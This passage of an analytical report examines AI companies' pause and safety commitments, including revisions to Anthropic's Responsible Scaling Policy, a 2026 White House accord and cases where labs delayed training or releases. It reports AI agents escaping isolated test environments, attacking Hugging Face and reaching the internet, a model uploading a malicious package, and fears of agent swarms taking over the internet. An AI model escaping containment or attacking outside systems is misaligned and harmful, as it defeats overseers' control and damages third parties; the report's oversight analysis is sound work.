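| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Tests suggest a "critical capability level" | Plan safeguards and argue for their adequacy before release | Google's internal governance bodies | Google DeepMind | No outside penalty |
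| Anthropic, July 2026 | A "highly capable" model, and certain conditions among rivals | Delay until safeguards are adequate | The chief executive and one designated officer | The board, on a proposal from those two | Internal investigation, with public notice optional |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Training and deploying frontier models | Controls, an internal check, an outside audit, board oversight | Company staff, a hired auditor, a board committee | Signatories meet to set standards | No penalty |

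In every row, the company either assesses itself or hires the assessor. California's SB 53 adds a little outside legal pressure by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. But Anthropic addresses such laws in separate documents, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its promises about delay, remains a "voluntary framework".

### Promises to test and publish

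Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised to test models for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons or hack computers, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish each model's abilities and limits, study harms to society, and build AI to help with society's greatest problems.

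None of these promises required a company to stop developing or releasing models. The promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies meant to keep them only until a law covered the same issues.

The companies also worded their promises vaguely, committing to reports on all "significant" new public releases. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model, and told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" version and published its model card about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaching its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. Nobody could settle either case from the text, because the companies had not agreed on what "significant"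 or "frontier" meant.

### A promise to stop, on the company's own terms

In Seoul, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Z.ai (then called Zhipu), went much further. They agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they would stay below them. In the extreme case where they could not, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

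This is a conditional pause that covers most of the industry and applies regardless of what rivals do. Yet the heads of the three leading companies had declined to sign the 2023 pause letter, probably because the letter set the pause's start date and length, whereas in Seoul each company would choose its own threshold and decide whether a model had reached it. A company can keep the Seoul promise by setting a threshold that no model will reach for years, or by raising it when a model gets close. Under the text, thresholds should be set with input from trusted outsiders, including governments "as appropriate", but none of them has a veto.

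The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but not all of them did. xAI had only a draft by then. It promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline too, and published it in August.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, also contained a conditional pause. OpenAI would rate each model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical after taking safeguards into account. It would release only models rated medium or below and continue developing only those rated high or below.

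The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still ties safeguards to how dangerous a system is, but it lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's.

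These conditions do constrain OpenAI, and the duty to announce the change is the most useful because outsiders can check it. But OpenAI could still keep lowering its standard as a careless rival lowered its own, provided OpenAI's remained slightly higher. The condition about overall risk is also easiest to meet when the danger is greatest, because the rival has already created much of it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has been hedged from the beginning. In the May 2024 version, the company said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment "or implement additional protocols". In February 2025 it added that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone adopts them. It presented these safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers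 adopted them too.

So at least ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, two of the three leading companies had made their restraint depend on what rivals did. The competition explanation predicts such clauses. They are hard to reconcile with the same companies' promise in Seoul to stop, which had no such exception.

### How Anthropic's pause promise ended

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This promise last appeared in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or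 deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

From October 2024, a footnote weakened even that promise by allowing Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Since version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has had two lists of safeguards. One contains what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do. The other is more demanding and contains what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says of these safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

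The gap between Anthropic's own list and the industry standard grows with the danger. Anthropic expects to meet the standard for models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. For models that could automate AI research, the standard requires a strong argument that neither top-tier states nor malicious employees, including the chief executive, could misuse or steal the model. Anthropic's own list at that level consists of research projects, monitoring, tests and published reports, and the company does not guarantee the result.

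In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) argued that its thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for the highest levels might also be impossible for one company to build. The research institute RAND describes security that could stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

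Anthropic could have kept the old wording by defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy. It deserves some credit for rejecting this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

These reasons for dropping a pause are not equally strong. An unclear threshold makes it harder to persuade others, but a company can still act when in doubt, as Anthropic did when it adopted safeguards before it was sure its models needed them. The pause was written for cases where a company can't build the necessary safeguards on its own, so that difficulty doesn't explain dropping it. Only a further argument, that stopping alone would do harm, explains why Anthropic removed the duty to stop.

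Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Under the old policy, the company would soon have had to do more.

### What Anthropic still promises about delay

An appendix to version 3.0 contains the commitments that depend on competitors. The two that involve delay apply only once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research.

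| Anthropic's position | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clearly ahead of every competitor | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Competitors are close, and all have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| Competitors are close, and at least one lacks strong safeguards | No promise to delay |

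The last row isn't in the appendix. It is what remains after the other two, and it is also the closest to how executives describe the industry today. (A further commitment covers cheap improvements. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.)

The word "all" makes the middle row hard to satisfy, because one secretive developer, in China or anywhere else, is enough to cancel the duty. As with a pause among many companies, a company that is 90 percent sure of each of five competitors is only 59 percent sure of all five, which falls short of the "strong evidence" the appendix requires.

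This promise is sensible in the assurance game, where each company wants to pause only if the others do. But if every company adopted it, each could wait for the others to show strong safeguards first, and none would have to delay. Anthropic hopes that developers who publish good evidence of their safety will break this deadlock, and it has promised a detailed risk report every three to six months as an early example.

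The commitment in the top row fits the prediction that competition makes a company more willing to slow down when it is far ahead. It would also limit how much the company could lose by slowing down, because the duty ends when a competitor catches up.

By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. When Anthropic added this sentence in April, it explained that it had always been free to pause and was only saying so more clearly. That is accurate, but rivals can't rely on a company to pause just because it is free to.

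The revisions also changed the threshold that both promises of delay depend on. In February, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Since July, the threshold is met if either Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. If capability normally grows as though effective computing power rose ninefold a year, doubling the speed would make that 81-fold a year.

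Under the second test, AI tools could speed up research enormously without crossing the threshold, as long as other factors slowed progress by a similar amount. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which would not produce a steady overall rate of progress. This is a fair reading of the aim, but it also shows that a company can postpone a duty to delay by redefining what triggers it, without changing the wording of the duty itself.

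Some of the revisions made the policy stricter. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors, can now demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to go ahead with a model. But if their case rests largely on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve it.

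### Was it a broken promise?

Technically, Anthropic changed its policy using the procedure set out in the policy, and did so before the situation it feared had arisen. The charge that it broke a promise rests on the promise's purpose. A commitment to stop is useful only if it holds when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment as that point approached.

Anthropic had also benefited from its reputation for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), its chief executive recalls that the company has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down what that practice was, so that those companies will copy it. Some recruits probably joined partly because of the pause promise, which Anthropic later gave up.

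Anthropic argues in its defence that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It would lose its place at the frontier, and could then no longer do safety research on the best models or influence everyone else. On this view, keeping the promise could make the world less safe, so a company that cares about the world should break it.

This argument is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. A company doesn't lose its ability to do research by waiting a few weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. Anthropic could have replaced the open-ended promise with a fixed one, such as a month's delay whenever safeguards were late, regardless of what its rivals did.

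The argument was already available when Anthropic first made the promise. That spring, Sundar Pichai had given much the same reason for not pausing. Anthropic answers that it had hoped governments would see the danger and help coordinate safeguards by the time models reached the higher levels, and that they had not. So the original promise was partly a bet that governments would make it practical to keep.

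In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He now wants legislation to govern the pace instead.

GovAI's analysts would rather a company be honest about what it can do than make a promise it won't keep, but they worried that rivals would respond by weakening their own policies. The worry is reasonable because rivals had earlier followed one company's lead in making commitments. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, which is among the best evidence that one company's promise can influence the rest of the industry.

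### The accord of September 2026

The newest accord calls for extensive checks on AI models but no halt to their development. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, which several models had recently done.

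The accord sets no threshold at which a company must hold a model back. A company could discover a serious danger, report it to the board, fix it after release, and still satisfy all four layers.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". That same week, Basu noted, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market flotation warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk statements have an obvious legal use in a prospectus, because investors can't easily sue a company for hiding a danger it has told them about.

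At first the accord had no deadlines. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the White House task force overseeing the accord adopted a charter in October. On 3 December the task force agreed deadlines with the six companies. Each company must form its internal team and hire its outside auditor by 31 December. Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies would face no penalty for missing this deadline. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies had also set January dates for board reviews.

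Oddly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before they finish the standards that the auditors will presumably apply. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the outside audits and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but her question is a good one, because an auditor that depends on six customers has a reason to keep them happy. Anthropic recognises this problem, and its own policy rules out reviewers whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

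### What the audits found

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero because they had disclosed nothing that earned a point, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent, close to the overall average.

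A company that scores zero here may still guard its weights. Companies have most reason to keep quiet about their security commitment, since a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. But a promise that nobody outside the company can check doesn't reassure rivals, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

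The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. For the 2025 editions, a panel of outside experts graded companies using public documents and questionnaire answers collected by the institute. In July 2025, the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. The July 2026 edition found that four companies had weakened or removed pause commitments.

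The institute has campaigned for a pause and a ban, so it is not a neutral judge of companies that abandon pause commitments. But readers can check this finding by comparing the old and new policies, and Anthropic's changelog confirms the most important case. The institute's opinions have more influence on how heavily it weighs a dropped commitment. Its assessment makes a company that deletes a promise it would never have kept look worse than one that leaves the same empty promise in place.

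A deeper weakness of both audits is that they mostly measure what companies publish. On the day of the accord, Basu noted, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had the best score in the White House audit. The two findings concern different periods and duties, but they show that a company can document its safety work well and still ignore warnings from the people doing it.

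A company can also lower its score by disclosing its own failures. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of ways it had failed to follow its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some specified test tasks without updating the policy, and left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area its tests could not show the safety margin the policy required. Outsiders would have struggled to discover most of this, and a company that kept quiet about similar failures would have looked more reliable.

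A score also cannot show whether a promise caused a company to act. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters against biological weapons, and that may well be true. But a company worried about lawsuits or its reputation might have built them anyway, and no document can show what it would have done without the policy.

### Do vague promises last longer than specific ones?

Anthropic publishes its revisions, so its record is the easiest one to test.

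| Specific promise | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Three days late once, then extended to six months |
| Test with a sixfold safety margin | Not shown in one area, then removed |
| Define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dropped in March 2025 |
| Protect ASL-3 models against most insiders | Exclusion widened to all sophisticated insiders in May 2025 |
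| Don't train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Replaced in February 2026 |
| Share unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff | Narrowed in July 2026 to at least 200 employees |
| Write sabotage reports on models clearly beyond Claude Opus 4.5 | Kept for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Beat outside hackers at finding ways around its biological weapons filters by January 2027 | Completed in October 2026 |

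Six of the eight promises did not hold. The vague ones have lasted much better. No signatory has had to rewrite its 2023 promise to "prioritise" research on harms to society, and the wording of the Seoul promise to stop has not changed.

OpenAI's best-known specific promise fared no better than Anthropic's. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team researching how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received close to that amount. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of announcing it.

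Part of this pattern is true by definition, because nobody can catch a company breaking a promise that has no clear meaning, so the company has no need to revise it. Some of the changes were also sensible. Anthropic found that testing every three months made its teams rush, and better tests every six months may be safer than rushed ones every three.

Specificity alone doesn't explain which promises failed, because the last two in the table were as precise as the others and were kept. The sabotage reports took some staff time. The red-teaming target, which Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records as finished almost three months early, was a research problem that the company could solve alone. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success and had listed the target among goals that are explicitly not hard commitments, so a company doesn't seem to need a formal obligation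 to follow through.

The promises that companies didn't keep were more likely to interfere with the release schedule or to require something the company didn't know how to do. The promise to pause did both, and it was the only one where how much keeping it would hurt a company depended on what rivals did. That fits the competition explanation, but also the simpler one about money, since a delayed release means lost revenue even without a rival.

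Anthropic's next dated goal is a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The goal is specific and requires little of Anthropic, so the company will probably meet it. A promise to develop AI more slowly for a stated period, whatever its rivals did, would be much harder to keep.

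## Cases in which AI companies did hold back

Companies have sometimes held back without having promised to. Several delayed or limited the release of a finished model, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also held up the training of new ones. Stopping training is more demanding, because a company that only delays a release can build its next model in the meantime.

### Delayed and restricted releases

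In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no product at the time, so the delay cost it little revenue. The delay also didn't keep the technology from others for long. Two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy in August, estimating that the computing cost about $50,000, and Salesforce released a slightly larger text generator in September.

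By holding back the first Claude, Anthropic may have given up the chance to release the first popular chatbot. By its own account, it trained the model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed.

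Google also held back. It announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021 but did not open a general chatbot to the public until March 2023. Both companies ended their restraint within months of a competitor's launch, as the competition explanation predicts.

GPT-4 is a less clear case. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it seven months later. OpenAI said it had spent more than six of those months making the model safer, and it let outside experts test it, including the group that later became METR. But any company would have needed some of that time to finish the product, and Microsoft was already running GPT-4 in Bing in February 2023. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it had asked forecasters how to keep the launch from intensifying the race. They suggested, among other things, waiting another six months, but OpenAI did not do so.

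In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations, including Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their systems first, and said it did not plan a general release. Anthropic gave up sales but kept developing models. Later that year it was testing a successor, Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, as Gangwar (2026) recounts in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

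### OpenAI's two training pauses

The first publicly known halt in training at a leading company followed an accident. In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut the agents down. It then stopped training for two weeks from late July while it improved its security and monitoring, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026).

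OpenAI announced this only on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a pause in "frontier training efforts" and a shift of resources towards safety. ABC News ran the headline *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Both suggest that OpenAI stopped work only on its most advanced models. By Kahn's dates, the two weeks were over before rivals could have responded by stopping too.

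The repairs failed on 20 September, when another OpenAI model got past its isolation during a test and reached the internet. OpenAI disclosed this five days later and said it was again pausing the training of its most advanced models. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, wrote that "all inference" for its most capable models had stopped too. Inference means running a model, so OpenAI's researchers had to do without their best unreleased models. The halt applied to models in development, and customers could still use the released ones.

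This time OpenAI said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then having testers attack the system again. Those conditions are better than a fixed two-week pause because they tie the length of the pause to the problem. But OpenAI alone decided whether it had met them, and outsiders could not be sure how much had gone wrong. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about it.

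OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, describes the company's return to frontier training. OpenAI had moved training and testing into offline environments with several layers of isolation. It then used its own strongest models to look for ways to escape these environments, and they found some. This was a more serious test than a staff review, but it meant that models OpenAI did not fully trust were checking their own containment.

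If the second halt lasted about a month, OpenAI's most advanced training stopped for a total of roughly six of the thirteen weeks between late July and late October. That is about a quarter of the six-month pause proposed in 2023, and it happened without any negotiation.

### Four companies agree to slow down

Between OpenAI's two pauses, the heads of its main rivals said publicly that the whole industry should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up.

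Two things had convinced him. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, at Anthropic and elsewhere. He also feared a more capable swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, which he wrote might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

Amodei also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to much effect, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

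This is a more respectable reason for changing one's mind than a change in the competition, because it depends on the technology. But it doesn't fully answer the 2023 letter, since companies could have written the shared safety protocols proposed in the letter based on the models they already had.

His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
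3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. They would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff.

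For the second step, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, because projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. For the third step, he ranked possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", just as Cold War missile treaties had left each side with its deterrent.

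The replies came the same day, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. An hour after the essay appeared, Musk wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent Alphabet, called the direction correct but said "the details need working through".

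Altman was the only one of the three who made a specific promise. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and added, "we will do the same", according to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026). He also said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. In June, by contrast, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

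Musk's endorsement deserves the least weight, because he had signed the pause letter in March 2023 and then launched xAI less than four months later. As Grech points out, his three-word endorsement required him to give up nothing. Hassabis's endorsement is also weak, because he no longer held the top executive job at Google DeepMind.

President Trump rejected the idea within two days. According to Grech, he called it a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the position by 17 September. David Sacks objected more sharply, daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, everyone would know they had been seeking votes or regulation that favoured them. His challenge was partisan but fair, because the companies could slow down on their own.

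### What they did next

Anthropic has done the most. Amodei wrote in his second essay on pacing that embedded evaluators had begun working with the company by the end of November. Admitting them fits the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma, but how much they can reassure a rival will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. No incident prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company will use the time to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it is dissatisfied with its progress.

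Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch attempts to use a model for harm, and some launches were delayed. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety work and was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Gangwar adds that Anthropic repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built tightly restricted computing clusters to guard its models against theft.

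Under the last measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to improve future models. The aim is to keep humans in control as each model helps build a better one. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer. He proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law.

Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days. If it must wait 14 days before using each model in its research, it has 76 days with that model before the next one arrives. A 60-day wait leaves 30 days. A 90-day wait leaves none, so its researchers would always be working with the previous generation. Anthropic's own rule would slow this cycle slightly, while the rule it wants for everyone could slow it a great deal. OpenAI's September halt, which kept researchers from running its most capable models at all, was probably a bigger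 interruption while it lasted.

Constantin notes that Anthropic had said weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Meeting that threshold appears to trigger the promises of delay in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei presented the delay as a proactive choice, which leaves open whether the policy would have required it.

OpenAI's main restraint since 12 September has been the halt after its second accident. It also put off its stock market listing. Altman told Fortune that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That could be a large sacrifice, but investors might also have been reluctant to buy shares in a company whose agents had recently attacked government websites. Altman promised to admit evaluators but gave no date, and OpenAI does not appear to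 have announced that any have started. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI said after Amodei's second essay that it also wanted to pace.

Google and xAI signed the White House accord but do not appear to have announced a pause or delay of their own. Constantin reports that, the day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's recent leap to AI self-improvement. Hassabis had endorsed an essay that named AI self-improvement as a reason to slow down.

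### How much did holding back cost?

Sceptics can point out that all the training delays have been short. OpenAI's first lasted two weeks, its second about a month, and Anthropic's is six weeks so far. Each company also decided for itself when to stop and what would count as ready to restart.

The timing also invites suspicion. Lotz (2026) observed in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Whenever Anthropic decided on the delay, announcing it after the listing meant that the news could not lower the price at which it sold those shares. The delay evidently did not threaten the business, since Anthropic could combine it with a stock market listing.

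OpenAI had less choice, because continuing as before after its agents had attacked outsiders would have exposed it to lawsuits and further embarrassment. Halting to fix a fault under that pressure is weak evidence of voluntary restraint. But accidents do not fully explain why companies hold back. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and most of them led to no announced halt in training. Anthropic's delay followed no particular accident.

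Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that a company which takes it upon itself to build superintelligence must also do everything in its power to change the circumstances that supposedly force it to. By that standard, six weeks is very little given the size of the danger. Soares also complains that Amodei changed the subject when a television interviewer asked him in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans.

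CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, and only then pause and spend its lead on alignment research. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month by then, too little to accomplish much. But if Anthropic's lead is already that small, a six-week delay could use up all of it. A critic who thinks the lead is that small could still argue that the delay is too short to make AI safe, but would struggle to argue that Anthropic gives up nothing by delaying.

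Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At Davos he described revenue that grew tenfold a year, or about 30 percent every six weeks. If the delay set all of that growth back six weeks, revenue on any later date would be about 23 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. That is a rough upper limit, and the true cost is surely smaller, since Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models, and such growth can't continue for long. Even a tenth of that loss would be far more than signing a statement costs.

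The best reply to the sceptics is that a company indifferent to the danger could easily issue a warning, but by delaying a release it would lose the same six weeks as a concerned company and gain nothing it values. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner made this argument about the first Claude in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study of how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. They treated Anthropic's decision to hold the model back as a costly signal, meaning an act that persuades because faking it would require a real sacrifice. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

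The argument is weaker for pretraining, because outsiders can't see when a company had planned to start training a model, though they can see that it hasn't released one. If Anthropic's computers or data would not have been ready before January anyway, Anthropic gave up nothing by making the announcement. There is no evidence that this was the case, and moving senior capabilities staff to other work would be an odd way to disguise it. But a rival has to take Anthropic's word for the original schedule unless the embedded evaluators can confirm it.

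Even a delay that certainly costs a company money does not prove that it puts safety above profit, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader that cares only about profit also slows briefly once the danger is high enough. So Anthropic's delay is better evidence that its leaders believe in the danger than that they would accept a large loss for the public's sake. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes the blog cited above as thezvi, credits the company with doing things he appreciates "at substantial cost", but at other times finds its conduct deeply disappointing. He also warns that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

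### What the cases have in common

| Case | Trigger | Length | Main cost | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of misuse | Nearly nine months | Little | Anyone |
| First Claude, 2022 | Fear of speeding up AI | Most of a year | Perhaps the lead in chatbots | Nobody at the time |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Safety work before launch | Seven months | Later revenue | Outside testers, in part |
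| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Skill at hacking | No end date | Lost sales | Anyone, for public access |
| OpenAI training, July 2026 | Accident | Two weeks | Lost research time | OpenAI |
| OpenAI training, September 2026 | Second accident | About a month | Lost research time | OpenAI |
| Anthropic releases, autumn 2026 | Weak misuse filters | Until they improve | Slipped launches | Anyone |
| Anthropic pretraining, November 2026 | Precaution | At least six weeks | Part of its lead | Perhaps its evaluators |
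| Anthropic's wait before research use | Precaution | 14 days per model | Slower research | Perhaps its evaluators |

In every case the company could reverse its decision at any time, and no competitor agreed to hold back too. The restraints on release lasted longer than those on training, which is consistent with the idea that companies would rather lose some revenue than fall behind competitors. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), staff at the frontier companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research.

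All the 2026 cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. That counts against a simple version of the financial explanation, which predicted that Google, with its greater financial freedom, would find slowing down easiest. However, Google may have had less reason to stop than OpenAI, whose accident was worse.

AI companies have now paused training unilaterally, but only for a few weeks. None has stopped for longer than the few months that usually separate it from its American rivals, or committed itself to a long pause regardless of what those rivals do. Companies have not yet adopted either of the two stronger forms of restraint, a coordinated pause or an enforceable agreement.

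OpenAI and Anthropic did not coordinate, so each stopped while the other was free to continue. OpenAI's halts added up to roughly six weeks between July and October 2026, and Anthropic's delay will take at least another six between November and January. If they had stopped during the same six weeks, both would have had the same time for safety work without losing ground to each other.

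## Whether the companies support rules that would bind them all

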